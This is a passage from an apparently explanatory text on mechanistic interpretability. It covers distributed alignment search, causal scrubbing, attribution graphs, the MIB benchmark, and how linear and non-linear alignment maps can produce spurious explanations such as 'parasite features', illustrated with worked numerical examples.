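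### Distributed alignment search

A researcher rarely knows in advance which activations to swap. Trying every group of neurons is infeasible in a large network, and it can fail even in a network with two hidden neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that should output "true" only when its inputs $p$ and $q$ are both 1. The hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

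$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \quad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \quad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

A positive output means "true", and the network is always right. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $p$ in the algorithm gives "true". But swapping $h_1$ in the network raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". Neither neuron holds $p$ by itself, but rotating the pair back by 20° gives two coordinates equal to $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation gives an output of 0.08, which is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

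Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose a layer and token position, and decide how many dimensions to give the variable. Keep the network's weights fixed throughout.
2. Start with a random rotation $R$ and apply it to the activation vectors from the base run, $h_b$, and the source run, $h_s$.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the rotated base vector with those from the rotated source vector, then rotate back. If $M$ is a matrix that keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

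$$\tilde{h} = R^{-1}\left[(I - M)\,R h_b + M\,R h_s\right]$$

4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, such as 12 in the addition example.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and repeat with many pairs.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training with different numbers of dimensions and scores the result on held-out swaps. The coordinates left in place can hold other variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also reserves some for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

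Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to do the double equality check described above, with arbitrary objects in place of 0s and 1s. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA on the training pairs, whereas a search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60%.

They also obtained 100% IIA in a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The proposed algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But they could split the subspace aligned with this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than a judgement about them. The algorithm's description of the variable was misleading even though the algorithm predicted every tested swap correctly.

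### A price check in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, for example if $3.50 lay between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them. For each algorithm, they trained a rotation at several token positions in seven of the model's 32 layers. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable. As a baseline, they measured IIA with random rotations.

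| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms that compare the amount with the limits score highest. The top two are compatible because the first leaves the second comparison unspecified. The first algorithm's score is higher than Alpaca's accuracy because a swap occasionally corrects one of the model's mistakes.

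The rotation matrix has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it might have produced the desired outputs without finding a mechanism that Alpaca uses. The strongest evidence against this is that the alignments kept working in new conditions. An alignment trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Another reached 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Wu and colleagues also trained DAS on a network with random weights. There, IIA reached as high as 0.69, about what a program that always gave the most common answer would score, but it fell to zero in the new conditions.

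### Causal scrubbing

DAS checks that swapping in a different value changes the output as predicted. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which makes swaps that should have no effect and scores the result by the share of the network's performance that remains.

In the addition example, the researcher's hypothesis implies that the activations for $S$ on (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 7) are interchangeable, because $x + y$ is 3 in both. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations for $S$ with those from (2, 1, 7), it should still output 6. If the activations held $x + z$ instead, the network would output 11.

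Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every swap that a hypothesis permits. It might take the activations for $S$ from (2, 1, 7) and those for $z$ from (8, 8, 3), since $z$ is also 3 there. It also replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on a randomly chosen input. This prevents a researcher from passing the test by assigning $S$ to activations that do nothing, like unit A in the counting network. In that case, the random replacements would disrupt the activations that carry the sum, and the output would change.

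The test is good at detecting hypotheses that leave out something important, but it doesn't penalise unnecessary detail. If a hypothesis claims that every detail of the input matters everywhere, each activation can be swapped only with itself, so the test changes nothing and the score is perfect. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allows the test to make substantial changes.

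### Attribution graphs

DAS and causal scrubbing both require someone to think of an algorithm first. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, help find candidate mechanisms for a particular answer by tracing causes through a substitute for the network that is easier to read.

To build the substitute, the researchers train a second set of weights to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features. A feature is a learned unit that often responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Only a small fraction of the millions of features are active on any one token.

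On its own, the substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore copy the attention weights from the original run and add terms that correct the substitute's errors, so that its output exactly matches the original's. With the attention weights and rescaling factors held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a constant. The graph shows the features and the strongest of these effects.

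A graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this in the original network, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This check supports the claim that the model finds the state before the capital, but it does not test every arrow in the graph. The correction terms stand for computation that the features do not explain, and because the attention weights are copied, the graph does not show why the heads attended where they did. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

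Another approach tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. They check whether the two networks' internal representations can be told apart by comparing both with these variants. A score of 1 means the representations cannot be told apart. On the indirect-object task, pairs of models within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73 on average and pairs within the Pythia family scored 0.92, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. The method can be used only after each network's circuit has been found.

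### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers often tested new methods on tasks and metrics they chose themselves, which made results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It uses four tasks: the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models include GPT-2 small and three newer ones with up to 8 billion parameters.

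One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits of many sizes, and the main score is the average gap between their faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs, with scores from 0.00 to 0.22. Exact patching of each connection did just as well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the attribution patching method. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow. They also mention interactions between connections as a possible cause.

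The other half compares ways of locating a variable, using IIA for every task except the indirect-object one. One variable is the carried 1 in addition. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping the carry should turn 42 into 32, because 0 + 7 does not produce a carry. Mueller and colleagues left out any pair for which the model got either original answer wrong.

The table gives IIA at the best layer. The neuron method learns which neurons to swap. The principal-component method takes the directions along which the activations vary most and learns which of them to swap.

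| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| Position of the right answer, Llama-3.1 | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 | 65% | 58% | 56% |

DAS did best overall, though not for the carry in Gemma-2. The low scores for the carry suggest either that these models do not add by carrying the way people learn to at school, or that they represent the carry in a place or form that the methods did not cover.

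Mueller and colleagues also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These features were no better than neurons. The comparison with DAS is somewhat uneven, because DAS learns its directions using the algorithm's predictions, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without any information about how they will be used. Still, a researcher who already has an algorithm in mind gains little from these features on the benchmark's tasks.

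*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods raised the benchmark's second circuit score, which measures average faithfulness and has no upper limit. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the combination scored 2.43, against 1.85 for the best gradient method in the original study. A score above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole network does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that help with a task, but a circuit that outperforms the network does not fully explain it.

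Only one team entered for locating variables, and it improved on earlier results by using non-linear alignment maps. These maps can find variables that no rotation would isolate, but an unrestricted map is provably too permissive to serve as a test.

### What a score of 85% leaves unexplained

Exact agreement is rare in networks trained on realistic tasks, so researchers usually report approximate abstraction. An IIA of 85% means that the network and the algorithm agreed on 85% of the tested swaps. How impressive this is depends on how often they would agree by chance. If the algorithm correctly describes a fraction $p$ of the swaps and the rest agree with probability $c$, then

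$$\text{IIA} = p + (1 - p)c, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{\text{IIA} - c}{1 - c}$$

For a yes-or-no task with $c = 0.5$, a score of 85% gives $p = 0.7$. For sums of large numbers, where chance matches are rare, the same score gives $p$ close to 0.85. Chance agreement is also higher when many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, because swapping activations that have no effect will always give the correct answer in those cases.

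The network's own mistakes can account for part of the missing 15%, because an algorithm that always gives the right answer will sometimes disagree with a network that doesn't, even if it describes the network's method correctly. In Alpaca, these mistakes seem to explain little of the gap. When Wu and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly, IIA for the algorithm with both limits rose only from 0.86 to 0.88. The remaining disagreements could come from a second mechanism, a variable that the chosen subspace only partly captures, or a mistake in the algorithm, and IIA does not distinguish between these.

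IIA also doesn't measure how confident the network is, since a "yes" at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. On the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues instead measured the squared difference between the logits the algorithm predicted and those the network produced.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, researchers test only a sample of swaps, so a measured score of 1 doesn't guarantee this. Wu and colleagues add that an algorithm with a perfect score may not be the only correct one.

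Because IIA is an average, it does not show where an explanation fails. A score of 85% could come from errors scattered across all kinds of input, or from an algorithm that is always right about small numbers and always wrong about large ones, if large numbers make up 15% of the test. Reporting IIA separately for different kinds of input would reveal the second failure, but only if the researcher thought to separate small numbers from large ones.

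## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Incompatible algorithms can pass the same tests, so even a perfect score does not show which algorithm a network uses. The more freedom a researcher has in choosing the alignment map, the easier it is to find a false explanation that passes.

### Circuits and algorithms that fit equally well

When a network has redundant units, several different circuits can pass the same test. Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if any unit is 1. If a researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, any one unit will reproduce the network's behaviour, and so will any pair or all three. All seven circuits are therefore perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest still leaves the three single-unit circuits, which share no units.

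In this case, only the circuit with all three units meets Wang and colleagues' completeness condition, which compares a circuit with the network after some of the circuit's components are removed from both. Without A, the circuit consisting only of A always outputs 0, but the network still copies the input through B and C. In a real network, though, researchers can only partly apply this condition.

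*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms could be aligned with the same small network, and that one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces of that network.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows that relabelling a program's variables can make it look like a different program. Both programs perform the double equality check from the previous section.

- The first program computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and $B_2$, which is 1 if the last two are equal. It answers 1 if $B_1 = B_2$.
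- The second program computes $D_1$, which is the same as $B_1$, and works out the answer $D_2$ directly from all four inputs. It then outputs $D_2$ and never uses $D_1$.

In the second program, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the last two inputs are equal. A researcher can therefore define $B_2$ as "1 if $D_1 = D_2$" and describe the second program using the first program's variables.

Suppose the base input has an equal first pair and an unequal last pair, so $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$. The source input has an unequal first pair, so its $D_1$ is 0. Copying $D_1$ from the source leaves the answer at 0, because the program ignores it. But if the researcher swaps $B_1$ and keeps $B_2$ at 0, the relabelling requires $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$. The answer becomes 1, as the first program predicts. All the other swaps also give the answers that the first program predicts.

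The answer changed only because the relabelling wrote a new value into $D_2$. Whether the second program implements the first therefore depends on what counts as a single intervention. The two programs differ if an intervention can set only $D_1$, but are indistinguishable if it can also adjust $D_2$.

Philosophers met a similar problem decades ago. Geiger and colleagues recount that, under early theories, a physical system carried out a computation if some mapping matched its states to the computation's states. Many philosophers came to think this was too lax because of a series of "triviality arguments". David Chalmers proposed in the 1990s that the causal relations between the system's parts must match too. Causal abstraction is a precise version of that proposal, but someone still has to decide which mappings to allow.

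### Matching any network to any algorithm

The relabelling above is not a rotation, so distributed alignment search could not have found it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it, provided that five assumptions hold:

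- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
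- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random real-valued weights. Language models can violate the third in theory, but in practice they seem able to produce every token.

The addition network from the previous section shows why the proof works. The researcher hypothesizes that the network computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. The alignment map converts each activation vector into new coordinates and can give every input a different value on every coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole input. The researcher assigns one coordinate to $S$ and leaves the others as they are.

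In an ordinary run, all the labels refer to the same input, and reversing the map restores the original activation. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 3), the swap gives the coordinate for $S$ the label for (4, 5, 3) and leaves the rest with the label for (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the researcher is free to choose which activation the reversed map sends it to, and picks one that makes the later layers output 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

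A researcher who thinks the network first computes $x + z$ can do the same by choosing an activation that makes the network output 9. Both researchers can repeat this for every pair of inputs and get a perfect score. They always have enough unused activations, because the mixtures can be listed one by one, while there are too many real numbers to list. The alignment map does the addition, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer.

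The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the alignment map. They applied it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Swapping in the other value should reverse the answer, for example from "Mary" to "John".

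A sufficiently complex map gave an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. The algorithm could also be matched to the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The formal definition requires the network and the algorithm to agree even without interventions, so a network that gets the task wrong cannot implement an algorithm that gets it right. IIA measures agreement only under swaps, so an explanation can score 100% even when the definition rules it out. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to the IIA would expose this particular failure.

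Complex maps also undermine claims about where a network stores a variable. In a small network trained on the double equality check, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which suggests that the two equalities are harder to recover there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps.

The maps could not fit every algorithm. One algorithm for the equality check copied the first object into a variable and did everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, even with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,280,000 examples, its IIA on those same examples did not exceed 55%. With only 1,000 examples, the training IIA exceeded 99%, probably because the map had enough capacity to memorise that many.

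One reply is therefore to require the map to work on new inputs. On the indirect-object task, the high-scoring maps had been trained on names that also appeared in the test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. Wu and colleagues' rotations for a network with random weights had also failed under new conditions. Testing on new inputs guards well against memorised answers, but only if those inputs differ from the training inputs in the right way.

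Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the method detects what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. They also cite evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses. More flexible maps can find mechanisms that the network doesn't have, and they call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

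### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make a network appear to use a mechanism it doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) add a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. An alignment map can still make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

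Suppose that two coordinates matter. The first, $g$, is the inert neuron, which is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". The second, $n$, determines the verb, which is "is" when $n$ is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is −0.5 for both:

$$h_{\text{man}} = (-1, -0.5), \quad h_{\text{woman}} = (1, -0.5)$$

Copying $g$ from the second sentence into the first gives (1, −0.5), and the verb is still "is". Now suppose the researcher rotates the coordinates by 45° and swaps along the diagonal direction $r = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The new activation is

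$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{man}} + \langle r,\, h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}} \rangle\, r = (-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)$$

The angle brackets give the difference between the two activations along $r$. This difference comes entirely from gender, but the swap adds half of it to $n$, and the verb becomes "are". The table compares the results with the predictions of a false algorithm in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

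| Base | Source | New value of $n$ | Network's verb | False algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 0.5 | are | are |
| Woman | Man | −1.5 | is | is |
| Man | Man | −0.5 | is | is |
| Woman | Woman | −0.5 | is | are |

If the researcher tests only swaps between a man and a woman, the false algorithm scores 100%. The last row shows that it is false, because swapping identical activations changes nothing and the model didn't write "are" after "the woman" before the swap.

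Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, to a steering direction, which changes the output. The model itself doesn't link them. It may use the discriminative direction for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

Their main theorem says when an invertible linear map can create such a link. Any linear swap of one coordinate reads the difference between the activations along a direction $r$ and writes it along a direction $w$:

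$$\tilde{h} = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w$$

Let $a$ be how far the swap moves the activation along the steering direction per unit of difference it reads. A swap must change the output if and only if it is between classes.

- **Between classes.** If the classes lie beyond $+d$ and $-d$ on the discriminative direction, the swap moves the activation by more than $2da$. This is enough if $2da \ge m + t$, where $m$ is the furthest that ordinary activations lie from zero along the steering direction and $t$ is the threshold beyond which the output is certain to change.
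- **Within a class.** If members of a class differ by at most $s$, the swap moves the activation by at most $sa$. This is harmless if $sa$ is less than $q$, the smallest distance between any ordinary activation and a threshold.

A suitable $a$ exists when

$$\frac{m + t}{2d} < \frac{q}{s}$$

This condition is easy to satisfy when the classes are tight and well separated, and it doesn't require the model to connect the two directions. The proof also requires the model's ordinary answers to agree with the algorithm's, a requirement the gender example doesn't meet.

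A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the difference. This makes parasites harder to create, but not impossible. The main condition for rotations is $d > m + t$, meaning the classes must be separated along the discriminative direction by more than the steering direction's whole working range. The example satisfies this condition, with $d$ about 1, $m = 0.5$ and a threshold at zero.

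### Parasites in trained models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, then tested it on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1B, the trained maps had strong effects across several layers.

They repeated the experiment on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best of these maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations may be finding parasites there too. For comparison, a map for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

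Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number in English, so this parasite is harmless. The carried 1 in addition is a more worrying case, because researchers did propose it as a variable that language models use. If they do, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, rotations only partly succeeded with the carry in Llama-3.1, but Sutter and colleagues' slightly more flexible map did much better.

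They then trained maps for false algorithms in which removing the carry lowers the answer by some other number. If that number is 3, the same swap should change 91 to 88. For every number from 1 to 9, a map reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Because the method finds a carry worth 3 as readily as one worth 10, its success is little evidence that the network uses either algorithm.

Removing the two coordinates gave further evidence against them. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random coordinates. About 45% of random pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model without its only record of the carry should have got roughly half the sums wrong. Self-repair could hide part of the damage, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Llama may also represent the carry somewhere else, or non-linearly. The experiment therefore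 discredits this alignment but doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable.

Testing on new inputs does not reliably detect parasites. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make a review's topic control its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, but the map still multiplied the odds of the intended sentiment by 37. It generalised because the topic and sentiment directions are both real and apply to new words, even though the link between them is false.

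Checking where ordinary inputs lie is more promising. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, the two classes were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. Ordinary inputs lay in a region where moving them did not change the output.

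This check fits Geiger and colleagues' view that we often want an internal state to count as representing something only if it has the right role in the working system, including both its causes and its effects. In the gender example, changing the subject from a man to a woman moves the inert neuron but not the coordinate that controls the verb. The causes and effects therefore belong to different parts of the system, which only the researcher's swap connects.

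That argument is harder to apply when the two directions are related in meaning. A parasite's direction must be "causally independent" of the other, a requirement that Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. They suggest it should normally be enough that the features are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along one direction does not affect the output boundary on the other. Gender and verb number clearly satisfy the first condition, but a carry and a change of 10 do not, so the case against the carry alignment has to rely on the geometry, the removal experiment and the false algorithms.

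### What would single out one explanation?

Some ambiguity is unavoidable if a researcher always swaps a whole block of coordinates together, because any reversible recoding within that block gives the same results. The researcher swaps the recoded values, the inverse map decodes them, and the network receives exactly the same activation. At best, such swaps can identify which information belongs to the block. To learn how the block is organised, the researcher has to swap parts of it separately, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did when they split BERT's supposed entailment variable into the identities of two words.

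Suppose the subjects in the man-and-woman example are now singular or plural, with $n = -0.5$ or $n = 0.5$, and the researcher looks for the true variable, number. The correct direction is then the $n$ axis. If the sentences combine gender and number in all four ways, every rotation whose swap direction is within about 13° of that axis scores 100%. IIA depends only on which verb the model ranks higher, so a small error in the direction does not change the score.

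If the swap must instead reproduce the source's value of $n$ exactly, only the $n$ axis passes. This result depends on which sentences are used. If every woman in them is plural and every man singular, a second direction, proportional to (2, 1) and 63° from that axis, also passes the exact test, because it carries over gender and number together. So in this small example, only one direction passes when the map is a rotation, gender and number vary independently, and the test compares exact values.

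With general linear maps, the same test determines the direction the swap reads along but not the direction it writes along, because the swap can change the inert neuron by any amount without affecting the verb. These maps all make the same predictions about the verb, so a researcher can reasonably treat them as one explanation.

The ten alignments for the carry are not a harmless class of this kind, because they give the same predictions for every ordinary sum but different predictions about how removing a carry changes the answer. Each almost always predicts the effect of swaps made through its own map correctly, so someone who only wants to lower Llama's answers by 3 could use the appropriate map, whether or not it is a parasite. But the ten cannot all be right about how Llama adds, and the removal experiment suggests that none of them is.

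## Do interventions put the network into states it never reaches by itself?

In the man-and-woman example, the swap produced the activation (0, 0.5), which neither sentence produces in an ordinary run. Interventions often combine parts of two ordinary activations into a mixture that no input would create. The network's response to such a mixture may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs.

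### Mixing two natural activations

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (0.9, 0) and another gives (0, 0.9). A researcher who copies the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second gets (0.9, 0.9). Each value occurs on ordinary inputs, but the combined point is about 1.27 from the centre, outside the disc.

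*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, proves that this happens with nearly any shape. For a disc of radius $r$, let $u$ and $v$ be the positions of the two activations relative to the centre. The mixture $(u_1, v_2)$ falls outside whenever

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$$

and it can lie up to $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes contains every mixture of its own points. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could cope with a tilted box by rotating the axes first, but no rotation helps with a disc. Copying a whole activation vector avoids mixing within the vector, though the activations at other positions still come from the other prompt.

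Grant and colleagues then compared natural and altered activations in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three methods:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations, known as mean-difference patching;
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of them;
- the DAS swaps from the price check in Alpaca.

They measured how far, on average, the altered points would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

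### Harmless and misleading departures

A departure from the usual activations is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ from the null space of $W$ has no effect, because $Wv = 0$ and so $W(h + v) = Wh$. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so the null space of that map has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. A departure can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the intervention changes only its size.

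Whether a departure from the network's normal states matters depends on the claim. A change in the null space doesn't affect the MLP's output, but it could still invalidate a claim about what each neuron contributes to that output.

Other departures produce the expected answer by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that adds up three units and answers "A" if the total is positive:

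$$U_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$U_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \quad U_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The average difference between the A and B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to each B activation changes the answer to A:

| Activation | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
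| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first altered activation succeeds only through $U_3$, which no ordinary activation switches on. Moving this activation to the nearest mixture of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), brings the total back to 0. But the second altered activation, which used an ordinary unit, also loses its effect when moved this way, so losing the effect does not prove that there was a hidden pathway.

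A hidden pathway can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. When the example is extended to include a third answer, C, the network with the first altered activation outputs "A" until a separate context value passes 0.75, then outputs "C". On ordinary inputs, the network doesn't output "C" until the context value reaches 1.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that searching for a direction to patch can create a pathway instead of finding one. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

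$$h = (x, 0, x), \quad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could change the output but is dormant (always 0). Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output. Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. Parasite features depend on the same geometry, but in their case the variable has no role in the behaviour.

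Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction for the repeated name's position, once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once among the neurons of that layer's MLP. This MLP has no significant role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference between the names on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

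| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The MLP might contain two real signals about position that normally cancel, so that patching only one would reveal its effect. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their analysis suggests that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain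 such a pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in the null space too, so a direction that follows their variation will usually have a disconnected part even when the explanation is right.

As evidence, they apply the test to $h_3$, the unit that really carries the signal in the small network. The part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so even $h_3$ would count as an illusion under the test. However, they get 1.8 by using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define patching by the line that a vector spans, so the vector has to be rescaled to length 1, which gives an output of 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 under this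 calculation, so the test does not distinguish the two in this network. It is more informative about GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

The two groups also disagree about whether the GPT-2 result is large enough to matter. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of the sentences right and their own alignments in Alpaca scored around 85%. They add that a patch could halve the logit difference just by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in principle, but GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 on these sentences, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that several components often share such a signal, so three effects of this size would change the answer.

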